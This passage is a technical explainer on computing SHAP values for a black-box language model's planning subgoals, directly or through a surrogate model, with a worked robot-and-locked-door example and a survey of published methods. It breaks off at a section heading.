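# Explaining a black-box language model's subgoals with SHAP on a surrogate model

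## Shapley values and the example used throughout

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a predictive model. It assigns each input a number, called its *attribution*, and the attributions add up to the difference between that output and a reference output. The rule for calculating them comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who act together might share what they earn. Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure what a game is worth to each player. Several groups had already applied it to predictive models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six explanation methods under one definition and named the family SHAP.

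Users of many large language models can send text and read the reply, but cannot inspect the weights or activations that produced it. Such a model is a *black-box text generator*. To find out which inputs drove its plans, an analyst can record many prompts and replies and reduce each reply to a *subgoal*, an intermediate objective such as "fetch the key". The analyst then trains a small model, the *surrogate*, to predict the subgoal from the inputs, and computes SHAP values on the surrogate with an algorithm such as KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes decision trees, linear models and decision rules among the models used as surrogates, because people can read them more easily than the model under study. The SHAP values describe the surrogate, and they explain the language model only to the extent that the surrogate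 imitates it well.

### Features, coalitions and the value function

Suppose a language model plans for a robot that has to get through a door. The prompt gives three facts: the door is locked, the key is in view, and the path is blocked. The model replies with a plan whose first subgoal is usually "fetch the key". How much does each fact contribute to that subgoal coming first?

A *feature* is one input variable whose influence the analyst wants to measure. The robot's scene has three: door locked (L), key in view (K) and path blocked (B). A *coalition* is a subset of the features that the analyst treats as present while treating the others as absent. The word is a relic of game theory, where the features were players. The *value function*, written v, assigns a number to each coalition, and in the robot's case v(S) is the probability that the first subgoal is "fetch the key" when only the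 features in S are present. Three features form eight coalitions:

| Features present | Probability of "fetch the key" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| L | 0.50 |
| K | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 |
| L, K | 0.90 |
| L, B | 0.40 |
| K, B | 0.20 |
| L, K, B | 0.70 |

These numbers are made up so that the arithmetic fits on a page. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, which matters a lot when every entry in the table requires calls to a language model.

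The values in the table depend on how the analyst defines "absent". Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the analyst replaces each absent feature with a reference value. These reference values are called *background data*, and a single row of them is a *baseline*. For the robot, the baseline is an unlocked door, a key out of view and a clear path. The entry for L and B therefore gives the model's behaviour when the door is locked, the path is blocked and the key is out of view. If the background data have many rows, the analyst fills in the absent features from each row in turn and averages the model's outputs.

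Lundberg and Lee arrive at this procedure through two simplifications. They define a coalition's value as the model's expected output given only the features in that coalition. This conditional expectation is hard to compute because the known features carry information about the unknown ones (a locked door may make it more likely that a key is lying around). If the analyst assumes that the features are independent, the conditional expectation reduces to a plain average over background rows. If the model is also linear, a single row of average values gives the same answer as the full set of rows. Either assumption may fail in a given application.

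With text, one can also delete the absent feature from the prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does this with lists of a patient's symptoms. Each symptom is a feature, and a coalition is a prompt that lists only some of them. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* instead describes replacing one place name with another so that the sentence stays plausible, but warns that this also changes what the attribution means.

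### The Shapley value, step by step

Add the features to the scene one at a time, in some order, and note how much the value changes as each one arrives. That change is the feature's *marginal contribution* in that order. A feature's *Shapley value* is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, with N for the set of all n features and |S| for the number of features in a coalition S, the Shapley value of feature i is

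$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i. The bracket is the change in value when i joins S, and the fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. For three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature and 1/3 when S holds two.

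Take the locked door. Joining the empty coalition, L raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.40. Joining K, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, which is 0.70. Joining B, it adds 0.30, and joining K and B together it adds 0.50. Weighted, these give

$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) = 0.467$$

The key in view joins the empty coalition, L, B, and L with B, in that order:

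$$\phi_K = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30) = 0.217$$

And the blocked path joins the empty coalition, L, K, and L with K:

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.20) = -0.083$$

The three values sum to 0.60, which is 0.70 − 0.10, the distance from the baseline to the full scene. Writing out the six orders gives the same result and shows where it comes from:

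| Order of arrival | L adds | K adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, K, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| L, B, K | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| K, L, B | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| K, B, L | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B, L, K | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B, K, L | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.217 | −0.083 | 0.60 |

Shapley values average over all orders of adding the facts because facts can interact. Alone, the locked door (L) adds 0.40 to the baseline and the visible key (K) adds 0.10, but together they add 0.80. In any single order, the surplus of 0.30 goes to whichever of the two is added later, and averaging splits it evenly. As a result, a reader cannot tell from the final values, 0.467 for L and 0.217 for K, whether the two facts contribute separately or interact.

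A method that needs less computation removes each feature once from the full scene and records the drop. It gives 0.50 for L, 0.30 for K and −0.20 for B, which also sum to 0.60, but only by coincidence. Naudot and colleagues give a case with two features that are worth 1 together and 0 separately. Removing either one loses the full value, so this method credits each with 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value of each is one half.

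### Four properties, and what they settle

*Efficiency* is the property that the attributions sum to v(all) − v(none). It follows from the table of orders, since every row starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.70. In Shapley's original setting, a coalition without players earns nothing, so the values sum to v(all). A language model returns something even for an empty prompt, so Naudot and colleagues measure from the value of that output. Subtracting the same constant from every coalition's value does not change any marginal contribution.

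*Symmetry* requires two features to receive equal attributions if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. The first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1.

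By the *null player* property, a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero. In a story from Lundberg and Lee, three men answer questions and together earn one dollar for each correct answer given by the best scorer. They get 5, 4 and 0 right. The third man never raises the maximum, so he receives nothing, while the other two receive 3 and 2 dollars. When Lundberg and Lee put the two stories to people recruited online, 30 for the first and 52 for the second, the most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is modest evidence that people find the division fair in very simple cases, but it is not evidence about whether an attribution is right for a complicated model.

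*Linearity* means that if a value function v is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution under v is the sum of its attributions under those two, and that scaling v scales the attributions by the same factor. Naudot and colleagues set this property aside because they never combine games. It is useful when the surrogate is an ensemble of decision trees whose output is a sum or average over the trees, because one can then explain each tree separately and combine the results.

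Shapley proved that only one rule has all of these properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists three axioms: efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Its efficiency axiom also covers the null player, because it requires that if the outcome depends only on a certain group of players, that group must share the whole payoff. The rule is still unique for an analyst who has one output to explain, and therefore only one game. Shapley's proof ranges over all possible games, but *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to impose the axioms on a single game, its restrictions to fewer players, and the sums and differences of these.

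Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from different premises, which suit predictive models better. *Local accuracy* is the same as efficiency. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input being explained gets zero attribution. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. They conclude that any method that explains an output as a sum of feature effects, but assigns effects that differ from the Shapley values, must violate local accuracy or consistency. The result assumes a given way of representing absent features, so it determines how to divide the 0.60 once the eight values are set, but not whether those eight values were the right ones to use.

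### Reading a negative value, and the role of the baseline

The blocked path has an attribution of −0.083. A negative value means that, averaged over the orders, the feature's presence lowered the output relative to the baseline. Here, a blocked path makes "fetch the key" somewhat less probable as the first subgoal, presumably because "clear the path" sometimes takes its place. "Fetch the key" is still the most likely first subgoal, at 0.70. The negative value doesn't mean that the blocked path is irrelevant or a mistake in the plan; an irrelevant feature would have received zero.

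The probability that the first subgoal is anything other than fetching the key is 1 − v(S). The constant 1 contributes nothing to any feature's attribution, so by linearity the attributions for "any other subgoal" are those for fetching the key with their signs reversed: −0.467, −0.217 and +0.083.

An average can also hide how much a feature's influence varies. When the door is unlocked, blocking the path doesn't change the probability, which stays at 0.10 if the key is out of view and 0.20 if it is in view. The blocked path's Shapley value of −0.083 comes entirely from scenes with a locked door, where blocking the path lowers the probability by 0.10 if the key is out of view and by 0.20 if it is in view.

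These figures all depend on the baseline. Suppose the reference scene instead had a locked door, with the key out of view and the path clear. Treating L as absent then changes nothing, because the door is locked in the baseline too, so L receives zero. The empty coalition now has the value 0.50, K receives 0.35 and B receives −0.15. The Shapley values sum to 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The language model and the scene are the same as before, but the values now explain why the model produced this plan given that the door was locked, rather than why it produced this plan instead of the one for an open door.

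If the background data contain both reference scenes in equal parts, each Shapley value is the average of the two earlier ones, again by linearity: 0.233 for L, 0.283 for K and −0.117 for B. The visible key now ranks above the locked door. Zhao and colleagues regard the choice of background as unsettled, whether the analyst replaces missing features with zeros, means or samples from a distribution. In a planning problem, the analyst can at least choose the background to match the comparison they want to make, though an attribution reported without its baseline is hard to interpret.

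## Why SHAP is hard to run directly on a language model

The eight probabilities in the robot's table were invented. With a real planner, the analyst has to get each one from the language model, and if that were easy, there would be little reason to train a surrogate. The usual argument that direct computation is infeasible rests on five premises: the model's weights and probabilities are inaccessible, its output is text, the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, the replies change from one run to the next, and a prompt with parts deleted may be unlike the model's usual input. There are good answers to most of these, and several groups have computed Shapley values by querying language models directly.

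### Inside the network or outside it

Running SHAP directly can mean working inside the network. An analyst could treat the neurons as players, switch off subsets of them and record how the output changes, but the attributions would then describe parts of the network and not the facts in the prompt. Some variants of SHAP for neural networks do attribute the output to its inputs. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed along with their general definition of SHAP, passes attributions backwards through the layers from the output. GradientSHAP averages the output's gradient (its rate of change as an input changes slightly) over points between the input and the background data. All of these methods need the weights, or at least a way to read and alter activations.

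Gradient-based methods suit text poorly even when the model's weights are open. Integrated Gradients, a close relative of GradientSHAP, needs inputs that vary continuously, but words are discrete. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) notes that one can turn words into vectors and differentiate with respect to those, but that the vectors may not preserve relations among the words, such as "strong" being more favourable than "weak".

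The other direct approach leaves the model whole and queries it with features removed. This is how one would fill in the robot's table, and it requires no gradients. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), for instance, masks some of the prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and records the probability that the model gives to the next token. Parcalabescu and Frank could do this because they worked with open models, which expose those probabilities.

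### Closed weights and hidden probabilities

If a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights private, nobody outside the company can use methods that need access to the network's internals. An analyst can run those methods on an open model instead, but the results explain the open model rather than the one the company sells.

A provider can return token probabilities without releasing the model's weights, but some return only text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) queried two of their models, Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, through an IBM service that returned only text. They also could not reliably obtain probabilities for DeepSeek-V3, although its weights are open. Access to probabilities differs by provider and model, so an analyst has to check it for the model being explained.

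If the probabilities are hidden, the analyst can still estimate them by sending the same prompt several times and counting the replies. If seven of ten replies begin with fetching the key, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. That error is large compared with most of the differences in the robot's table, so the analyst needs more replies, which makes the work more expensive.

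### Turning a reply into a number

The Shapley formula subtracts one coalition's value from another's, so each value has to be a number. A classifier provides one because it assigns a probability to each output on a short list. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) explain in *TextGenSHAP* that this fails for generated text because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, and the analyst sees only the few that the model produces.

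One solution comes from the theory of voting. It treats each part of the prompt as a voter helping to elect an answer. A part's score for an answer is the average increase in that answer's probability when the part joins a coalition of other parts. Decreases count as zero, so the analyst can ignore answers that never appear, but the scores can't show that a part makes an answer less likely. For example, the blocked path never raises the probability of "fetch the key", so its score for that subgoal would be zero, whereas its ordinary Shapley value is −0.083. Its influence would appear as a positive score for some other subgoal, such as "clear the path".

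A more common solution is a *scalarizer*, a rule that turns generated text into a number. Most scalarizers compare the reply to a reduced prompt with the reply to the full prompt and measure how similar they are. TokenSHAP, a 2024 method, treats every token of the prompt as a player. It compares replies by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, according to *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Two replies that describe the same plan in different words would therefore score as different.

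Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scalarizers within MExGen, their framework for attributing a reply to parts of a long prompt. One of the six needs token probabilities. It takes the original reply y, with ℓ tokens, and calculates how probable the model finds that reply after reading an altered prompt x:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The other five need only text. One compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. BERTScore makes a similar comparison word by word. Two use an auxiliary language model, for example to calculate how probable the original reply would be as a continuation of the new one. The last uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

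These rules give different attributions. On news summaries written by DistilBART, a small open model, rankings from the two embedding scalarizers correlated at 0.91, and rankings from the two that use an auxiliary model correlated at 0.95. Rankings based on the model's own probabilities correlated with the other five at only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using the probabilities where they are available and found BERTScore the closest substitute. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 per cent judged the BERTScore explanations truer to how the model had produced its summary, against 35 per cent for the probability-based ones. But people cannot see which words the model relied on, so the survey measures how convincing an explanation looks.

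Text output can thus be converted to a number for SHAP, but the analyst's choice of conversion partly determines the answer. A similarity score covers the whole reply, including its wording. The robot's table covers only whether fetching the key comes first, so it doesn't change if the model rephrases the same plan.

### The doubling of coalitions

Twenty features form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions. With ten replies per coalition, explaining a single output takes 10,485,760 calls. If the calls ran one after another at one second each, they would take about 121 days. Naudot and colleagues add that the problem is worse for models that reason at length before they answer, because each call costs more.

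The obvious remedy is to evaluate only a sample of the coalitions. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) does this for agents, which are language models that can call external tools such as a calculator or a search engine. It treats the tools as the players, evaluates every coalition that leaves out exactly one tool plus a random share of the rest, and scores each reply by its similarity to the reply with all tools available. With eight tools and a share of one half, this takes about 130 evaluations instead of 256.

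Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on queries about arithmetic, share prices and encyclopedia facts. Across three runs with three tools, the attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. When four irrelevant tools were added, the relevant tool averaged an attribution of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07, and the relevant tool ranked first for six of seven prompts. Removing the top-ranked tool lowered the similarity score by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the bottom-ranked one. This last comparison is weak evidence because the attribution is itself calculated partly from the drop when a single tool is removed. The queries were also easy, since one tool plainly fit each. Horovicz acknowledges that the scores do not isolate effects that two tools produce only together.

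Sampling a fixed share does not stop the doubling. The table compares it with the approach of Parcalabescu and Frank, who sample 2n + 1 coalitions for n tokens:

| Features | All coalitions | Calls at ten replies per coalition | Coalitions with a one-half share | Coalitions with 2n + 1 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,560 | 131 | 17 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 40,960 | 2,053 | 25 |
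| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | 524,297 | 41 |

Forty-one evaluations are feasible, but they cover a tiny fraction of a million coalitions, and a second random sample may give noticeably different attributions. Naudot and colleagues criticize TokenSHAP for this.

Grouping tokens into larger features reduces the number of players. FeatureSHAP, developed by Vitale and colleagues, explains models that write or summarise computer code. It splits a prompt into meaningful segments, such as a requirement or a program statement, and treats each as one feature. In their illustration, a prompt of 200 tokens becomes eight features, which reduces the number of coalitions from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. For prompts in ordinary language, a second language model splits the text, and the software checks that the segments add up to the original exactly. Grouping loses detail, because each segment receives a single attribution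 however many facts it contains.

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and kept only cases where the model's output stayed identical. They dropped prompts with more than 12 features, which removed about 13 per cent of the code-generation prompts and 6 per cent of the summarisation prompts. The attributions are shares that sum to 1. Across four models and both tasks, the irrelevant sentence received an average share of 0.010 to 0.049, with a median of zero, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 under random attribution.

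This test is easier than it seems. The filter guarantees that deleting the irrelevant sentence from the full prompt changes nothing, so one of the sentence's marginal contributions is zero by construction. It is also unclear how many coalitions were used to produce the results, because the paper justifies the limit of 12 features by the computation that exact values require, yet reports a sampling ratio of zero. In a harder version of the test, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same benchmark, and simply asking GPT-5-mini to assign the scores did nearly as well, with averages of 0.014 to 0.031 against 0.009 to 0.035 for FeatureSHAP.

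TextGenSHAP combines grouping with detail by scoring whole documents first, then sentences within the documents that matter, then words within those sentences. Enouen and colleagues timed it on two T5 models, already small by the standards of 2023, with ten documents in the prompt and 100 random orders of the features. Ordinary Shapley sampling took 12.3 hours per explanation on the smaller model and 20.3 hours on the larger. The coarse-to-fine search cut this to about 49 minutes and two hours. A further technique uses a reply already seen as a guess for the reply to a reduced prompt, then checks the guess in a single pass through the model. This brought the times down to 10 minutes and just over an hour, but it requires control over how the model runs, so someone who queries a closed model cannot use it.

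MExGen also works from coarse to fine, and it uses only algorithms whose number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of text units. One of them, a variant of SHAP, varies only the neighbours of the unit under study. Monteiro Paes and colleagues judged the attributions by deleting the highest-ranked parts of the prompt, up to 20 per cent of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen beat the SHAP library's own method for long texts on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Llama-3 answering questions about a passage, the SHAP variant scored 57.0 and the library's method 38.5. The simplest method, which removes each unit once and does not average over coalitions, scored 54.9, so it found the most important passages almost as well as the SHAP variant. However, it can go badly wrong when two features matter only in combination. MExGen also matched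 or beat rankings that the language models produced when asked to explain themselves. On Granite-3.3, a small model, MExGen scored about twice as high or more when it used token probabilities, and it led by less with a text-only scalarizer. On DeepSeek-V3, where only text was available, it led clearly on one set of news articles (12.3 to 12.7 against 10.5) and barely on another (13.5 to 14.1 against 13.5).

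Naudot and colleagues describe a similar compromise, a *sliding window*. The analyst computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, keeping everything outside the window in the prompt. The window then moves by one feature, and each feature's final value is its average over the windows that contained it. A window of one feature is equivalent to removing each feature once, and a window that covers all features gives the exact Shapley values.

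On the robot's scene, with the facts in the order L, K, B and a window of two, the first window covers the door and the key while the path stays blocked:

$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.40, \qquad \phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20$$

The second covers the key and the path while the door stays locked:

$$\phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.30) = 0.35, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.10 - 0.20) = -0.15$$

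The averages are 0.40 for L, 0.275 for K and −0.15 for B. They have the same ranking and signs as the exact values of 0.467, 0.217 and −0.083, but they sum to 0.525 instead of 0.60. They also depend on which features are neighbours in the list. However, the method needs at most 144 coalitions for 20 features and a window of three.

### Replies that change between runs

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce different plans. Calculating Shapley values requires each coalition to have one fixed value. Naudot and colleagues analyze what happens when a coalition's value varies.

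The first problem is that the attributions may lose the efficiency property. The calculation uses each coalition, other than the empty and the full one, both as the situation after one feature joins and as the situation before another does. These terms cancel when the attributions are added up if the coalition has the same value each time, but they may not if the analyst queries the model afresh for each use. Suppose the prompt with a locked door and a visible key gives 0.90 when the analyst measures what those two facts add, but 0.80 on a fresh set of replies when the analyst measures what the blocked path adds. The attributions then sum to 0.633 instead of 0.60.

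Symmetry and the null player property hold only conditionally. A feature gets zero if it is never *observed* to change the value. With random replies, even an irrelevant feature will sometimes appear to change the value, so the guarantee rarely applies in practice.

The analyst can fix this problem by storing the result for each coalition the first time and reusing it wherever that coalition appears again. Every coalition then has one value, and all the properties hold again. This also reduces the number of evaluations from n·2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 24 to 8 for the robot. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing results can make the model look more predictable than it is, since a single stored reply may be unusual. Averaging several replies reduces the noise, but the analyst must still store and reuse each coalition's average to restore efficiency.

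They tried these variants on gpt-4.1-mini with the patient prompts, using four to ten symptoms and a low level of randomness. The benchmark was the full Shapley calculation with fresh replies. As the number of symptoms changed, the stored version's agreement with the benchmark was the most consistent. Agreement varied most when each symptom was removed once, and a window of three fell between the two. The benchmark is also random, so some of the disagreement comes from noise in both it and the variants.

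Stored averages still have sampling error, which one can calculate for the robot. The variance of an attribution is the sum of the variances of the coalition values, each multiplied by the square of its weight in the Shapley formula. With ten replies per coalition, the locked door's 0.467 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the door clearly matters. The blocked path's −0.083 has a standard error of about 0.09, so ten replies are too few to establish its sign. With 100 replies per coalition, the standard error falls to about 0.03, but three features then require 800 calls.

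Setting the model's *temperature* to zero also removes most of the randomness, because the model then always picks the most probable token. Vitale and colleagues did this. Each entry in the robot's table would then be 0 or 1. If fetching the key is the most probable first subgoal in two entries, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, both entries become 1 and no longer show the effect of the blocked path. The attributions are stable, but they describe the model at a setting that its users may never choose.

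### Prompts with pieces missing

Removing features can produce very strange prompts. When FeatureSHAP explains a summary of a program, it deletes statements from the program, and some coalitions lack the line that defines the function. The model's reply to such a fragment may reflect how it handles broken input more than the importance of the missing line. TextGenSHAP fills the gaps with a padding token, but the surrounding text is just as incomplete.

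MExGen reduces the problem by limiting how many units it removes at once, which keeps every prompt close to the original. But small coalitions carry much of the weight in the Shapley formula (in the robot's case, the empty coalition alone carries a third of the weight in each attribution), so a method that leaves them out does not compute Shapley values.

Replacing features with neutral wording works better than deleting them. Chen and Guo give an example with FinBERT, a model that rates financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It rates a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter at about 0.94. For the baseline, they drop the word "strong", change "earnings" to "financial statement" and change the quarter to a year, and the rating falls to −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the quarter, which sum to the 0.98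 difference between the two ratings. Every coalition is a more or less readable sentence, but someone has to choose neutral wording for each feature.

This premise is a bigger problem for some kinds of feature than for others. An agent with one fewer tool is still an ordinary agent, and a robot prompt that says the door is unlocked reads as naturally as one that says it is locked. The problem is greatest for free text, because a passage has no natural alternative.

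### A survey question as a favourable case

All these difficulties are smaller when the prompt is a form with a few fields and the answer is a number. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer a Bank of England survey on household views of inflation. Each prompt described a person by age, income, housing and other characteristics, then gave recent price rises and asked how prices had changed over the past year. The model picked from a list of ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of the chosen range as the output, so they didn't need a similarity-based scalarizer.

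The price information covered food, restaurants, energy and everything else. The researchers merged food with restaurants, which left three features and eight coalitions, as in the robot's scene. They replaced an absent feature with its average value from 1989 to 2021, so energy inflation became 4.2 per cent instead of the 88 per cent of early 2023. Every prompt was therefore complete and read normally, though some described an odd economy in which energy prices rose sharply while other prices rose at their average rates.

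They also ran a simpler comparison, in which they raised energy inflation and kept the other signals at their averages. This gives only one of the four terms in energy's Shapley value, and the two measures can differ because the signals interact. The main finding was that the model reacted strongly to food prices, much as human respondents do.

The model's average answer depended on the temperature. For the November 2022 survey, it was 2.15 percentage points above the human average at temperature zero and 0.44 points above it at 1.5. The higher setting also produced unusable replies and less coherent answers about future years, so Anesti and colleagues based the later analysis on temperature zero. At both settings, individual personas' answers had almost no correlation with those of the people they imitated. The Shapley values explain how GPT-3.5-turbo responds to price information, but not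 how a given household does.

### What remains of the infeasibility argument

Only the premise that the model's internals are inaccessible holds without qualification, and only for closed models. Methods that need gradients or activations are unavailable there, and no amount of querying replaces them. Analysts can work around the text output, random replies and missing probabilities with more calls or with choices they must defend. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, which rules out exact values for long lists of features but not for the handful that many planning prompts contain. It is therefore too strong to call direct querying "infeasible" when there are few features.

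For the robot, running SHAP directly may even be the better choice. With three yes-or-no facts and one baseline, the eight coalitions are also the only eight scenes that can occur. The 800 calls needed to determine the sign of the blocked path's contribution would be enough to explain all eight, so a surrogate would add nothing. A surrogate becomes more useful when there are many features, or when features take many values. Explaining each new output directly then requires its own set of coalitions, but the analyst can collect a surrogate's training data once and reuse the surrogate for every explanation.

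## Subgoals as the unit of output to be explained

Before training a surrogate, the analyst has to decide what it should predict. This could be the next token of a reply, one of its sentences, the whole answer, or the robot's eventual action. A subgoal is an intermediate objective that the language model generates on the way to the final goal. It falls between the wording of the reply and the robot's action.

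Planning systems use "subgoal" in roughly this sense. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a method for long household tasks in a text-based simulator, prompts a language model for exactly four subgoals. In its prompt, each subgoal is an outcome or milestone ("WHAT to achieve, not HOW") and may take several actions. The robot-planning framework in *ProLoop* (2026) adds conditions that software can check. For "heat the mug", it compares the desired conditions with the current state and classes the subgoal as ongoing, deviated or completed. Such conditions also help with labelling, because two differently worded objectives are the same subgoal if the same state of the world would complete both.

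### What each unit keeps and discards

| Unit of output | Question it lets one ask | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Why did this word come next? | The meaning that different wordings share |
| Sentence | Why did the model write this statement? | The rest of the plan, and the equivalence of paraphrases |
| Whole answer | Why did the reply as a whole come out this way? | Which part of the reply a fact influenced |
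| Subgoal | Why did the model choose this objective? | Wording, stated reasons and the means of carrying it out |
| Final action | Why did the robot make this move? | The objective that the move served |

An explanation of token probabilities can get even the direction of a feature's effect on the subgoal wrong. Suppose that with a locked door, a visible key and a clear path, 30 per cent of the planner's replies begin "Fetch the key" and 60 per cent begin "Pick up the key". With the path blocked, the shares are 45 and 25 per cent. Blocking the path raises the probability that the first word is "Fetch" from 0.30 to 0.45, but lowers the probability that the robot goes for the key first from 0.90 to 0.70.

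Sentences have the same problem, and one sentence can also contain two objectives ("get the key and unlock the door"). If a scalarizer scores the whole answer, a closing remark may change the score as easily as the plan does. Final actions involve no wording, and they are the right unit if only the robot's behavior matters. But a step to the left may take the robot towards the key or towards the obstacle, so an explanation of the step mixes the two.

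Predicting only the first subgoal can also hide differences between plans. "Fetch the key, then unlock the door" and "fetch the key, then ask permission to unlock the door" have the same first subgoal, and a safety reviewer may care about exactly how they differ. The analyst can predict the entire ordered list instead, but four subgoals can be ordered in 24 ways, and each order needs its own examples.

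### Why a small model can learn the choice

Replies can vary so much that few would occur twice in the records, and a small model could hardly learn to predict their exact text. Predicting which of four subgoals a reply pursues is ordinary classification. The surrogate takes the facts of the scene and returns a probability for each subgoal, and 1,000 recorded replies provide an average of 250 examples per subgoal. SHAP can explain each probability directly. Because the four probabilities always sum to 1, a feature's attributions sum to zero across the subgoals.

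In simple environments, the list of subgoals is short. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) covers nine tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and lists one to four sequential subgoals for each. One task, for example, requires a key, then a door, then the goal square. But the count depends on the analyst. The paper lists one subgoal for a task with six connected rooms, whereas a study discussed below lists four for a task with four rooms. A coarse list is easier to learn but can hide the choice the analyst wants to explain.

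*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) shows that a small network can learn to propose subgoals in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. The network predicts the next subgoal from the current state, the final goal and the instructions. After further training by trial and error, the system succeeded in 56 per cent of games and took 3.0 seconds per game, compared with 52 per cent and 164.4 seconds for a planner that queried GPT-3.5.

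However, the network learned from subgoals produced by a Python function, not from a language model's choices in each state. A language model wrote the function after reading 50 human demonstrations, and the function splits any demonstration into subgoals. SHAP values for the network would mostly describe how people played and how the function divided up their games. To explain a language model's choices, the training labels have to be those choices.

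### Three encodings

The analyst then has to turn each stated subgoal into a label. In *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser (2025) compared three ways to encode subgoals in MiniGrid. They wanted a language model to teach reinforcement learning agents, and were not trying to explain the model. They gave the model the whole grid as a matrix of symbols, and it listed its subgoals, each with a short instruction and a pair of coordinates. They told it to choose objects of interest and not movement patterns.

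The first encoding uses only the *coordinates*, as an offset from the agent's square such as (1, −2). This suits an agent that has to walk somewhere, but it is a poor label for a surrogate because the same yellow key has a different offset in every level, so one objective gets many labels. Coordinates also depend on both what the model chooses and how well it reads a grid. In one environment, the model DeepSeek named the right object for 91 per cent of subgoals but gave the right square for only 33 per cent.

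An *object representation* replaces the location with three numbers for the object's type, colour and state. A key has type 5, yellow is colour 4, and the state records whether a door is open, closed or locked. The label stays the same wherever the key lies. The numbers are only codes, so the surrogate should treat each combination as a category. Otherwise it would treat a ball (6) as halfway between a key (5) and a box (7). The encoding also omits the verb, so picking up the yellow key and putting it down would receive the same label.

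The third encoding keeps the *text* but matches it to a fixed pool of phrases. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues built the pool by listing every object with its attributes and adding a suitable action, which gives entries such as "pick up the yellow key" and "go to the locked green door". A small language model converts each entry into an embedding of 384 numbers. It does the same for each new instruction, and the software picks the pool entry with the highest cosine similarity:

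$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. In an earlier version of the work, *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) used no pool and gave the agent embeddings of the raw text. They found that the same subgoal could be phrased in several ways, and proposed a fixed pool as a remedy.

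### Two phrasings that fit and one that does not

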